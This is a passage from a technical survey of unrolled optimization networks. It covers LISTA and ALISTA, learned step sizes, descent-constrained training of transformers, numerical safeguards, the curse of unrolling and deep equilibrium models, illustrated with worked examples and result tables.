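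The data-fit term now measures the error after unmixing the columns, and the penalty is a fifth of the original one.

| Code | Distance from true code | Written objective | The layer's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISTA after three iterations, (1.52, 0.36) | 0.60 | 0.265 | 0.2194 |
| Minimizer of written objective, (1.9, 0) | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.0430 |
| Learned layer, (1.98, 0) | 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.0398 |
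| True code, (2, 0) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.0400 |

The layer still has a precise interpretation, but an engineer who assumed it minimized the written objective would be wrong about both the penalty and the meaning of the data-fit term. The difference matters when signals are noisy. If a measurement error turns the signal into (2, 0.04), the layer outputs (1.95, 0.03), while the minimizer of the written objective is still (1.9, 0). The layer's answer is closer to the truth overall, but it wrongly includes a small amount of the second column.

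Because W₂ = I − D⁻¹D is zero, the layer's output also doesn't depend on its input code, and further layers would change nothing. This is possible only because D is invertible. Dictionaries for sparse coding usually have more columns than the signal has entries, and when they do, no matrix can separate all the columns exactly.

Adding a third column, (0.6, −0.8), shows why. For the other two columns not to affect the first coefficient, its row of Wᵀ would have to be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. The best available row is (1, 0), whose inner product with each of the other columns is 0.6. The threshold has to remove this interference, which takes the network several layers.

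With W = D and the signal (2, 0) again, the first layer has (2, 1.2, 1.2) before thresholding. A threshold of 1.2 removes the two false coefficients but also reduces the true one, leaving (0.8, 0, 0) and an error of 1.2. In the second layer, the interference is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so a threshold of 0.72 is enough, and the code becomes (1.28, 0, 0). The error falls by 40% in every layer, and the thresholds shrink with it, as the theorem requires.

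### Computing the matrix instead of learning it

If the purpose of W is to limit interference between columns, the designer can calculate it from the dictionary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, choose the matrix W that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of WᵀD, on condition that each column of W has a product of exactly 1 with the matching column of D. The condition preserves each coefficient's response to its own column, and the minimization reduces its response to all the others. This calculation uses no training data. The layer is

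z ← h_θ( z − γWᵀ(Dz − x) )

and training adjusts only the step size γ and the threshold θ of each layer. For a 16-layer network with the 250 by 500 dictionary, the formulas give these totals:

| Network | What it learns | Trainable numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LISTA | W₁, W₂ and a threshold per layer | 6.0 million |
| Coupled LISTA | W and a threshold per layer | 2.0 million |
| Coupled LISTA with one shared W | W, and a step size and threshold per layer | 125,032 |
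| ALISTA | a step size and threshold per layer | 32 |

In Liu and colleagues' noiseless test, ALISTA ended with the lowest error of the four networks, and ordinary LISTA was clearly the worst. Their coupled network also let large coefficients skip the thresholding. With noise, ALISTA performed about as well as the other coupled networks. It trained in 6 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for the coupled network with a separate W in each layer.

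For guaranteed linear convergence, the theory also predicts that the ratio θ/γ in each layer should be proportional to the largest error remaining in the code, summed over its coefficients. Liu and colleagues plotted the trained values and found that they followed this rule. This is unusually good evidence that learned parameters kept an assigned meaning, since the researchers had a specific prediction and could check it against measured errors. They also proved, under further conditions, that LISTA-type networks cannot converge faster than linearly, so learning the full matrices could not have improved the order of convergence.

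The guarantee applies only to codes with fewer than (1 + 1/μ̃)/2 nonzero coefficients, where μ̃ is the strongest interference that remains between two columns under the best possible W. For any 250-by-500 dictionary, μ̃ is at least about 0.045, so the condition allows at most 11 nonzero coefficients. The test codes had about 50 on average, so the theorem doesn't cover ALISTA's success on them.

ALISTA also depends on knowing D. When Liu and colleagues trained it on randomly perturbed dictionaries and tested it on others, it did worse than FISTA, which needs no training. They then added a network that computes a new W for each perturbed dictionary. This version beat FISTA as long as the perturbations were at most slightly larger than those in training.

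Another weakness is that every signal gets the same step sizes and thresholds. Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020), in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, point out that values trained to work on average are often poor for individual signals. They use an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to choose the step sizes and thresholds for each signal, which improved recovery most when there were few measurements. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) describes the LSTM as a "black-box" model that takes in past residuals and updates. Each step size and threshold still has a clear role in the layer, but there is no longer a simple explanation for its value.

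### Learning step sizes alone

Chen and colleagues' theorem is about networks that converge to the true code. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if a network converges to the minimizer of the written objective instead. They used the coupled layer, which has a matrix W, a step size and a threshold. If the parameters converge with depth, and the outputs converge to the minimizer for all signals (after rescaling to a standard size), then W must approach a multiple of D, and the threshold must approach the value that ISTA would use with the corresponding step size. The deep layers thus become ordinary ISTA steps, and only their step sizes remain to be learned.

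This is because the minimizer balances two forces. The unexplained part of the signal pulls each coefficient in use away from zero, and the threshold pulls it back. At the minimizer, the match between the unexplained part and each column in use equals the penalty α in absolute value. In the two-column example, the unexplained part is (0.1, 0) and its match with the first column is 0.1. A layer leaves the minimizer unchanged only if its own two forces also cancel. For them to cancel with every signal, each column of W must point in the same direction as the corresponding column of D. The layer with Wᵀ = D⁻¹ doesn't meet this condition, and when given the minimizer (1.9, 0), it returns (1.98, 0).

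Ablin and colleagues therefore proposed learning only one step size per layer. Longer steps can help because ISTA's usual step size allows for overlap among all the columns, while a sparse code uses only a few. If the two-column network is at (1.85, 0), only the first column is in use, so a step size of 1 is safe and reaches the minimizer exactly in one step. The usual step size, 1/1.6, reaches only (1.88, 0) in one step.

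The networks were trained directly on the objective, with dictionaries of 64 by 256 entries. When the penalty was 0.8 of the level at which the whole code becomes zero, learning only step sizes worked best. At 0.1 of that level, the codes were less sparse and left less room for longer steps, and the coupled form of LISTA worked best. ALISTA's matrix works well for recovering true codes, but it is not a multiple of D, so the network did not converge and could not minimize the objective, as the theorem predicts.

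A network that learns only its step sizes may not solve the optimization problem it was derived from. In *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025) trained the step sizes of a network of 120 ISTA layers to recover sparse signals with 300 entries from 210 noisy measurements. When they trained it to minimize ISTA's objective, it reached nearly the same answer as ISTA in fewer steps. When they trained it to match the true signals, it recovered them more accurately but didn't minimize the objective.

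An ISTA step of any size leaves the minimizer unchanged, so this second network can only have missed it by not converging to it. Its learned step sizes, which are large for the first 20 layers and small afterwards, fit that explanation. Anyone can read the 120 step sizes, and every layer is an ISTA step, yet the output is not the minimizer that ISTA was designed to find.

Nagahisa and colleagues also unrolled a version of the algorithm that penalizes the number of nonzero entries instead of their size. With this version, both ways of training gave similar accuracy and improved on the untrained algorithm. But the network trained on true signals did far worse than the untrained algorithm when the test signals were much less sparse or much noisier than the training signals. A network can therefore overfit to its training conditions even if it learns only step sizes.

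### What the theorems leave to training

The convergence theorems for coupled LISTA and ALISTA prove that good parameters exist, but as Shlezinger and colleagues state, existence results do not guarantee what standard training will find. The results on the form of the matrices have a similar limit, because they assume that the network converges. The evidence that training has found good parameters comes from measurements on particular networks, mostly with synthetic signals and a known dictionary.

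Few guarantees cover training itself. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a result by Shah and colleagues for LISTA networks with more parameters than training samples: under certain conditions on the starting weights, gradient descent brings the training error to zero. But a network of that size may be able to fit its training data with many different sets of weights, and the result doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the coupled ones.

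Karan and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a network that learns much less of the algorithm. They unrolled approximate message passing, kept its matrices fixed and trained only a small neural network in place of the thresholding function. If the coefficients of the signal are statistically independent, and some further conditions hold, enough training brings the error on new signals as close as desired to the error of the same algorithm with the ideal function.

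## Training the network without losing the algorithm

Designers usually train all the layers of an unrolled network together and score only the last output, so the earlier layers need not behave like steps of the algorithm.

### What the last output leaves open

Layers can depart from the algorithm even if training adjusts only the step sizes. Suppose an objective with two unknowns equals ½e₁² + 5e₂², where e₁ and e₂ are the remaining errors in the unknowns. A gradient step of size μ multiplies e₁ by 1 − μ and e₂ by 1 − 10μ, so a step of size 1 removes the first error and a step of size 0.1 removes the second. A two-layer network with these step sizes, in either order, reaches the minimum from any starting point. The table shows the objective when both errors start at 1.

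| Step sizes | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, then 0.1 | 5.5 | 405 | 0 |
| 0.1, then 1 | 5.5 | 0.405 | 0 |

The first layer of the first network multiplies e₂ by −9, and the second layer corrects this. The first layer's output is therefore badly misleading if read as a partial answer. But both networks get a perfect score on the final output, so training does not favor the second.

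Layers with more freedom can depart further from the original algorithm. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, unrolled gradient descent on a least-squares problem and let a small neural network choose each layer's step. They trained the network so that its last output would match the minimizer. On a test example, the estimate moved in opposite directions and jumped close to the minimizer only in the last one or two layers. When they added noise at the third step, the network finished further from the minimizer than it had started, while gradient descent recovered. They concede that such noise is artificial, but the test shows that the trained network doesn't behave like gradient descent.

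Training with a loss on only the last output can stop the algorithm from taking any steps. *Deep-Unfolded Coordination* (2026) gives an example with ten gradient steps on a function that has two valleys. The loss is the distance from the last estimate to the lowest point of the deeper valley, but the first estimate is in the other valley, where going downhill can increase that distance. Unless training produces steps long enough to jump across, the lowest loss possible without going uphill comes from setting all ten step sizes to zero. Using the function's value as the loss would favor downhill steps again, though the loss would still depend only on the last output.

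### Scoring the intermediate layers

The simplest remedy is to include the intermediate estimates in the training loss. As described earlier, this also improved the final image in every combination that Chen and colleagues tried on small image patches. Shlezinger and colleagues describe weighting the loss of layer k by log(1 + k), so in a ten-layer network the last estimate counts about 3.5 times as much as the first. This discourages useless early layers, but training can still make an early estimate worse if that improves later ones enough.

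Sequential training is stricter. The designer trains the first layer alone, usually freezes it, then trains the second on its output, and so on. Each layer has to improve on its input as much as it can, even if a smaller improvement would help the next layer more. In the two-unknown example, the best first step from (1, 1) is slightly longer than 0.1 and lowers the objective to 0.4046 instead of 0.405. The longer step leaves a small error in e₂, so even the best second step reaches only 0.030, while joint training can reach zero.

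Scoring every layer also takes more computation. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) reduces this by scoring only the last layer and five randomly chosen intermediate layers for each batch of training examples. Any intermediate layer might be chosen, so none can drift for long without affecting the loss.

### Descent constraints

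A descent constraint requires every layer to lower a chosen function by a set fraction. Hadou and colleagues propose using either the length of the objective's gradient or the estimate's distance to the minimizer as this function. The gradient constraint doesn't require known solutions, but it can lead the estimate to the wrong minimum if the objective has several. The distance constraint avoids this problem but requires computing the minimizer for every training example.

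They also add noise to each layer's input during training. The two-unknown example shows why this can matter. Without noise, the network with step sizes 0.1 and then 1 lowers the objective at every layer. But if an error of 0.1 enters e₂ between the layers, the second layer multiplies it by −9, and the objective ends at 4.05. Training with noise of that size would reveal that the second layer violates the requirement to lower the objective.

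*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the idea to problems whose answers must stay within limits, such as dividing transmission power in a wireless network. One neural network produces candidate answers, and another sets the penalty for breaking each limit. Training constraints require the first to shrink a gradient at every layer and the second to reduce the amount by which the answers exceed the limits. In the plotted example, both networks' estimates moved towards the optimum with mild oscillations when trained this way, but swung widely and missed it when trained without the constraints. The layers are general neural networks, so only the training constraints tie them to the original algorithm.

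Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, extend the method to transformers. Let f be the training loss, such as a classification error, and let f(l) be its average when one reads the answer from layer l. They solve this problem:

minimize f(L), subject to f(l) ≤ (1 − α) f(l − 1) for every layer l

Here L is the number of layers and α is the required reduction. Neural networks are hard to train under strict constraints, so the researchers turn each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λₗ, called a multiplier. The combined function is

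f(L) + Σ λₗ [ f(l) − (1 − α) f(l − 1) ]

and each round of the primal-dual training loop does the following:

1. It runs a batch of examples through the network and records the loss at every layer.
2. It subtracts the permitted loss from the actual loss to get each layer's violation.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the combined function.
4. It raises the multiplier of each layer that violates its constraint and lowers the others, but never below zero.

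Suppose α is 0.2 and the loss goes from 0.60 to 0.55 across a layer. The highest permitted value is 0.48, so the violation is 0.07 and the layer's multiplier rises. If later training brings the loss down to 0.45, the multiplier falls. The loop finds the penalty weights that a designer would otherwise have to guess. It adds almost no computation, because the forward pass has already produced the intermediate outputs.

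A network can meet the descent constraints simply by making its early outputs worse, since a high loss is easier to reduce. The researchers therefore also hold the first layer to a fixed reference value. The constraints can be too strict for any network to meet. Over 24 layers, a 20% reduction per layer would take the loss below half a percent of its starting value. The researchers therefore add slack variables, which let a layer miss its target for a penalty. The slack makes training feasible but weakens the descent that the constraints were meant to enforce.

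### Why the guarantee is probabilistic

Training uses average losses over a finite sample, so a layer that meets its constraint in training may violate it on new data. Under the theorem behind the method, each layer meets its constraint, up to a small margin, with probability 1 − δ. More training examples shrink the margin. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give the probability that all L layers succeed as (1 − δ)ᴸ, which treats the layers as independent. For 24 layers, this probability is 79% when δ = 0.01 and 29% when δ = 0.05.

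A second theorem shows that occasional failures don't prevent convergence. As the number of layers grows, the lowest average loss reached by any layer so far comes within a fixed margin of the best possible loss. A larger α makes this margin smaller. However, the result is about ever deeper networks and about the best layer, which need not be the last.

The constraints also apply only to averages over examples, so they don't guarantee that every layer reduces the loss for a given input. In a RoBERTa classifier trained with α = 0.2 and no slack, the loss on individual examples fell in 70.8% of the steps from one layer to the next. The median ratio of one layer's loss to the previous layer's was 0.82, close to the target of 0.8.

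### Results on text, video and a language model

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 24 layers, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. They used the same linear classifier to get a prediction from every layer. After ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19, whereas after constrained training it fell much more smoothly through the network.

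The researchers then added random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. With noise 1.65 times as large as the embeddings' own variation, accuracy was 65% when α was zero and more than 75% when α was 0.5. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. Constrained RoBERTa also did better when random characters replaced some letters and some words were missing. The benefits were smaller on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

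For video denoising, the researchers trained three architectures on three sets of surveillance footage. ViT is a standard vision transformer, while UT and DUST are transformers derived by unrolling. At noise levels above those in training, they count five of the nine comparisons as wins for the constrained network, three as comparable and one (UT on Avenue) as slightly worse. The table lists errors from their full results, averaged over all the test noise levels. It gives the constrained network's error first and, for each network, uses the tested depth with the lowest average.

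| | Avenue | ShanghaiTech | UCSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 7.1 / 7.1 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 23.2 / 23.5 |
| UT | 12.6 / 13.4 | 13.4 / 11.5 | 11.2 / 11.5 |
| DUST | 14.5 / 15.9 | 13.1 / 13.5 | 12.4 / 13.3 |

By this measure, UT on ShanghaiTech is the clear exception, and most of the other differences are small. The DUST comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. The constrained version learned a separate dictionary for each layer, whereas the unconstrained version had to use the same one in every layer, so the constrained version also had more parameters.

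Constrained training failed in four DUST runs, which ended with average errors above 100, while most runs scored between 12 and 20. The researchers attribute this to the primal-dual loop, which had not converged to weights that satisfied the constraints, and they advise checking for this at the end of training. Some unconstrained DUST runs also had large errors, up to 63.

The largest test used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it to follow instructions, with and without the constraints, and had GPT-5 choose the better of the two models' answers. On clean input, the constrained model won 50% of the comparisons after a correction for length, so the constraints did not visibly worsen its answers. With noise 1.5 times as large as the embeddings' variation, it won 69.9%. In one example, the models were asked for the parts of a system that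 learns to play Atari games. The unconstrained model's list included monitors, mice and a moose, while the constrained model gave a coherent but vague answer.

### Descent on which function?

In all these experiments, the task loss decreases from layer to layer. For RoBERTa, this means the shared classifier gives better answers, on average, when applied to later layers. An engineer could use this to see how early the model settles on an answer, but not to learn what any layer represents or how it improves the answer, because two networks with identical loss curves could perform completely different computations in their layers.

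UT and DUST also have their own objective, from which their layers were derived. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues constrain only the task loss and rely on the architecture to lower this second objective, although they point out that training may violate the conditions under which it does. Constraining the network's own objective, as Hadou and colleagues do with their gradient constraint, comes closer to preserving the algorithm. But many algorithms can lower the same objective, and the constraint doesn't determine which one the layers follow.

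### Staying near the original algorithm

Another approach restricts the network's parameters instead of its outputs. Zhang and colleagues use it to narrow the algorithmic alignment gap in their texture classifiers. They start from the scattering transform, an algorithm that measures the statistics of a texture. It filters an image with wavelets (small wave-shaped patterns of several sizes and orientations), takes absolute values, repeats these two steps and averages the results over the image. A convolutional network can perform these operations exactly.

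Training has two phases. The first keeps the wavelets fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the statistics. The second trains everything, but adds to the loss a penalty of λ times the distance between the current filters and the original wavelets. A larger λ keeps this distance, called the fine-tuning radius, smaller but doesn't set a hard limit on it. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, with all the training data.

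| Network | DTD (textures) | EuroSAT (satellite images) | MINC-2500 (materials) | SuroTex (textures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact algorithm, trained classifier | 35.4 | 87.1 | 40.6 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 40.8 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.1 | 42.3 | 93.2 | 53.3 | 98.0 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 43.3 | 94.5 | 57.2 | 98.9 |
| Random starting filters, no penalty | 34.1 | 92.0 | 55.4 | 98.8 |

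With plenty of data, keeping the network close to the algorithm with the strong penalty lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 7.2 percentage points compared with no penalty. The drop is largest on the photographs of materials, which look least like textures. With little data the penalty makes almost no difference. On a tenth of DTD, the scores are 19.1% with the strong penalty and 19.3% without. This fits the theory Zhang and colleagues offer for their method. They prove a bound on the gap between training error and test error that is proportional to the radius and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. A network with half the radius therefore needs about a quarter of the data for the same bound.

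The researchers tested whether the filters kept their meaning as wavelets. A wavelet's values must sum to zero, and the filters trained from random starting values clearly did not meet this condition. The typical fine-tuned filter came much closer, although the worst ones got worse with more training data, especially without the penalty. The researchers also fitted the nearest wavelet of the original type to each filter. Filters that had changed less in training resembled their fitted wavelets more, and with λ = 1 the sizes and orientations barely changed.

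These measurements support the claim that the filters are still wavelets, at least with the strong penalty. They don't show that the whole network still computes the original statistics, because fine-tuning also lets the network combine colour channels that the exact algorithm keeps apart. A small radius also doesn't always mean a small change in behaviour. In the two-unknown example, gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.19 but diverges with 0.21.

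A designer can also keep the wavelets fixed and learn new layers between them. Zhang and colleagues trained an existing network of this kind for comparison. It reached 69.6% on MINC-2500, far above every network in the table, but only 21.9% on DTD. It also had several times as many parameters as their own network.

### Falling back to a classical step

Safeguards check the network while it runs and don't change how it is trained. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020) describes the general form. A learned layer proposes an update, and the method measures how far a step of a conventional algorithm would then move the estimate. This distance is small near the solution, so the method can measure progress without knowing the solution. It compares the distance with a reference value based on earlier progress. If the proposed update fails this test, the method discards it and takes a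 conventional step instead.

*Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) uses a simpler check for learned step sizes, which are often much larger than the classical guarantee allows. If the objective rises by more than a set factor, the method switches permanently to the default step size, so at most one iteration has to compute two updates.

A safeguard can worsen the result more when it rejects a layer that raises the objective temporarily but allows later layers to reach a lower value. In the network with step sizes 1 and then 0.1, the first layer raises the objective from 5.5 to 405, so the safeguard would reject it. Two default steps of 0.1 give a final value of 0.328, whereas the network would have reached zero without the safeguard. Networks trained only on their last output are the most likely to contain these temporary increases.

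Unlike a descent constraint, a safeguard protects each input, including inputs unlike the training data. But it needs an objective that one can evaluate while the network runs, and it doesn't make the learned layers easier to understand. If it often falls back on the classical algorithm, the result is reliable because of that algorithm rather than the learned layers.

### The curse of unrolling

A different problem arises when designers use a few steps of an algorithm to learn a parameter of the objective, such as the penalty weight, but care about the fully converged answer. They need to know how the minimizer would change with the parameter. Differentiating through the steps gives an estimate that approaches the exact value as the number of steps grows, but its error can grow before it shrinks. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur et al., 2022) gave this effect its name.

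A problem with one unknown shows the effect. The objective ½ux² − x has its minimum at x = 1/u, so the correct derivative of the minimizer with respect to u is −1 at u = 1. The table shows gradient descent from x = −9 with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Error of the estimate | Computed derivative | Error of the derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 3.26 | 4.26 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 2.82 |
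| 50 | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.29 |

The estimate improves at every step, but after nine steps the error in the derivative is more than four times as large as at the start, and the derivative has the wrong sign. Raising u lowers the minimizer but also speeds up the algorithm, and the second effect is larger while the estimate is still far below the minimizer. Training would therefore adjust u to make up for slow convergence, even though u is supposed to describe the problem.

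The computed derivative is correct for the output after nine steps, so a network that runs the same nine steps in training and in use is unaffected by the curse of unrolling. The curse matters when someone uses the learned parameter in a conventional solver or interprets it as a fact about the problem.

*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) traces the initial growth to a term in its error bound proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹. Here k is the number of steps, and each step multiplies the error by ρ, which is below 1. The term can grow at first because of the factor k, but the power of ρ eventually shrinks it. A poor starting point makes the term larger. Scieur and colleagues found that shorter steps can avoid the initial growth but slow convergence.

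Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation. This also saves computation, since differentiating a step backwards takes about three times as much computation as running it. The computation needed to run and differentiate 500 steps is enough to run 800 and differentiate the last 400. In their least-squares tests with 30 and 40 unknowns, where convergence was slow, leaving out the largest share of steps they tried worked best. It hardly helped when the steps were short, because short steps caused little growth anyway. The best cutoff depends on constants that users rarely know, but starting each run from the previous solution has a similar effect and doesn't require a cutoff.

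## Checking that the trained layers do what they are named for

Descent constraints and penalties encourage layers to follow an algorithm, but someone still has to check whether a particular trained network does. Experts describe the same designs differently. Shlezinger and colleagues rate networks that learn only solver settings or objective parameters "fully interpretable", as they do the original algorithms. Melnyk and Neumayer write that a network with separate parameters in each layer can no longer be read as optimizing one fixed loss. Both descriptions could apply to the same network, because the rating is mainly about single layers while the objection is about the whole network. Each of the four claims about unrolled networks therefore needs its own test.

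| Claim | Test | What a pass shows | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The architecture follows an algorithm | Set all parameters to their classical values and compare every layer's output with the algorithm's | The network is able to carry out the algorithm | The outputs differ, or no classical values exist |
| Each parameter has a role | Compare parameters with known true values, or change one and predict the effect | The parameter still stands for the quantity it is named after | Good outputs from a wrong dictionary, or a change with the wrong effect |
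| Each intermediate state is a partial answer | Plot the objective and the error after every layer | Stopping early gives a usable estimate | The estimate wanders and jumps to the answer in the last layers |
| The output minimizes the objective | Compare it with a converged solver's answer, and run extra layers | The output is at the minimum and stays there | The objective ends above the minimum, or the output drifts |

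The architecture test can reveal a mistake in the derivation, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. For example, the MRI network of Sriram and colleagues omits an operation that matters when the scanner has several coils, and comparing the network with exact gradient descent should reveal the difference.

### Plotting the objective layer by layer

For each test example, one records three numbers after every layer: the value of the written objective, the distance from the layer's output to the objective's minimizer (which a conventional solver can compute) and, in simulations, the distance from the output to the true answer. One then compares these with the same numbers from the original algorithm, run for the same number of steps.

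A network can end above the objective's minimum because it stopped too early or because, like the learned layer with Wᵀ = D⁻¹, it found an answer closer to the truth. Measuring the distance to the true answer as well as the objective distinguishes these cases.

Hadou and Ribeiro point out that occasional violations of a descent constraint don't add up, because later layers also shrink the errors that earlier ones introduced. An occasional bump in the curve therefore matters less than whether later layers remove it. If every later layer halves the error, a setback in layer 3 of 10 shrinks to 1/128 of its size by the end, while a setback in the last layer keeps its full size.

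If each layer has its own objective, the one the original algorithm was designed to minimize doesn't have to fall at every layer. Shlezinger and colleagues accept this as long as the final output does well on the original goal. To confirm that such layers are optimization steps, one would have to work out each layer's objective and check that the layer lowers it.

For sparse coding, a more specific check is to count the columns each layer uses that are missing from the true code. Melnyk and Neumayer show that in coupled LISTA, with suitable thresholds and sparse enough codes, no layer uses such a column. ISTA can use them, as its first iterations in the two-column example showed. The count helps to show whether a trained network behaves like the one in the theorem.

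### Running the network past its trained depth

ISTA gets closer to the minimizer the longer it runs. If a trained network still carries out such an algorithm, extra layers should improve its output or leave it unchanged. In *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021) tested this on networks that use the same learned component in every layer, so they could add a layer by repeating the existing one.

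Networks based on proximal gradient descent reconstructed MRI scans with eightfold acceleration well only at the number of iterations used in training. When they ran for more iterations, they produced significantly worse images with severe artifacts. Ten-iteration networks for deblurring and for compressed sensing, which recovers an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, had the same problem.

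A network's error can fall at every layer even if its updates don't depend on how much error remains. Suppose the correct answer is 1, the estimate starts at 0 and every layer adds 0.1. The error falls steadily to zero at the tenth layer, so a layer-by-layer plot up to that point shows no problem. The problem appears only with extra layers, which keep adding 0.1 and bring the estimate to 2 by the twentieth.

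If every layer has its own parameters, the trained network has none for an extra layer. One can repeat the last layer instead, preferably after disturbing the output slightly. In the earlier problem with two unknowns, the network with step sizes 0.1 and then 1 reaches the minimum exactly, so repeating its last layer changes nothing. But a disturbance of 0.001 in e₂ grows to 0.73 after three repeats.

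### Equilibrium networks

Gilton and colleagues' remedy was to train the network at its resting point instead of after a fixed number of layers. Write f(x; y) for one layer, where y stands for the measurements. An equilibrium network outputs an image x that satisfies

x = f(x; y)

so another layer would change nothing. The simplest way to find this image is to apply the layer until the result changes by less than 0.1% per iteration.

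Training requires the derivative of the resting point with respect to each parameter θ. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dx/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where J contains the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. For a single unknown with f = 0.5x + θ, the resting point is 2θ and the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, as it should. The formula doesn't involve the earlier iterations, so the computer doesn't have to store them. Training an unrolled network requires storing all of them, which is one reason why these networks usually have only five to ten iterations.

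The comparison was between equilibrium and unrolled networks with the same number of parameters. Training used 10,000 photographs of faces for deblurring and compressed sensing, and 2,000 knee images for MRI. The scores are in decibels.

| Task | Unrolled: gradient / proximal / ADMM | Equilibrium: gradient / proximal / ADMM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deblurring, more noise | 32.23 / 31.64 / 31.45 | 32.43 / 31.87 / 32.30 |
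| Deblurring, less noise | 36.10 / 36.92 / 36.14 | 37.99 / 37.84 / 37.95 |
| Compressed sensing, fourfold | 29.32 / 29.65 / 29.09 | 31.46 / 31.51 / 31.64 |
| MRI, eightfold | 31.13 / 30.97 / 31.82 | 32.01 / 31.02 / 31.38 |
| MRI, fourfold | 32.44 / 32.49 / 32.56 | 33.41 / 33.66 / 33.72 |

The equilibrium network scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs. On these tasks, restoring a property of the original algorithm usually improved accuracy but made the networks slower. For fourfold MRI, the proximal version took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.25 seconds for the unrolled network. The proximal version also needed an accelerated solver, which combines several past estimates to choose the next one. With plain repetition instead, it scored 31.86, below the unrolled network.

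Repeating the layer is certain to converge to a single image if the layer is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. For gradient descent with short enough steps, it is enough that the learned component's correction to an image always changes by less than the image does. For the proximal and ADMM versions, the proof also requires the measurements to determine the image. They don't in accelerated MRI or compressed sensing, where Gilton and colleagues only observed that the iterations seemed to converge.

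*i-DEQ* (2026) adds momentum so that these networks reach equilibrium in fewer iterations. *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Mehta, Kitichotkul and colleagues, 2025) trains them without true images by relying on symmetries, such as the fact that a rotated image is still plausible. Its networks did better with the full derivative above than with a common shortcut that leaves out the inverse matrix.

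At the equilibrium of a proximal gradient layer, the learned component exactly undoes the data-consistency step. If that component is the proximal step of some penalty, the image is a stationary point of the objective, which is a point with zero slope, such as a minimum. Otherwise, the image may be stable without minimizing anything.

### Is the learned component a proximal step?

Many unrolled networks use a general denoiser in place of the algorithm's proximal step. *What's in a Prior?* (Fang, Buchanan and Sulam, 2023) starts from a theorem about when a function is a proximal step. A continuous function f is the proximal step of some penalty exactly when f is the gradient of a convex function ψ. The penalty doesn't have to be convex.

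For a smooth network, this gives two conditions on J, now the matrix of derivatives of the denoised image with respect to the noisy one. J must be symmetric, so slightly brightening pixel 1 of the input must affect pixel 2 of the output exactly as much as brightening pixel 2 of the input affects pixel 1 of the output. And uᵀJu must never be negative, so a small change u to the input can't move the output in the opposite direction. A single clear violation proves that no such penalty exists. Passing on a sample of images is weaker evidence, because the conditions must hold for every image.

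Fang and colleagues avoid this sampling problem by building a network that always passes. Their learned proximal network first computes a single number, ψ(y), from the noisy image y. Its architecture keeps ψ convex, partly by forbidding negative weights between layers. The gradient of ψ is the denoised image f(y), and the penalty follows from

R(f(y)) = yᵀf(y) − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

Soft-thresholding with a threshold of 1 is a simple check. Its ψ is ½(|y| − 1)² when |y| is above 1, and zero otherwise. At y = 3, the output is 2 and ψ is 2, so R(2) = 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. The correct penalty is the absolute value of the output, which is also 2. Evaluating the penalty of a particular image requires first searching for the input that the network turns into that image.

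The architecture guarantees that the network is the proximal step of some penalty, but the training loss determines whether that penalty is the right one. The researchers showed this with numbers from a Laplacian distribution, for which the correct proximal step is soft-thresholding. Networks trained with squared or absolute error learned a different function, because these losses favour the mean or median of the plausible answers, while the proximal step returns the most likely one. They therefore designed a loss that rewards only answers very close to the true one, and a network trained with it came much closer to soft-thresholding.

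Nobody knows the correct penalty for handwritten digits, so the researchers inspected the learned one. It rose as they added noise to the images. When they gradually blended one digit into another, it rose and then fell, which makes sense because a half-blended digit doesn't look like a real one. No convex penalty can behave this way. These checks would expose an absurd penalty, but not one that ranks realistic images in the wrong order.

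The restriction on the architecture reduced accuracy only slightly. On 20 blurred photographs of faces, the learned proximal network scored within 0.2 decibels of the best competing denoiser at all four combinations of blur and noise. Fang and colleagues also prove that ADMM with this network converges to a stationary point of the objective if its parameter ρ is large enough. This guarantee applies to ADMM run to convergence, so it doesn't cover a network that stops after ten layers.

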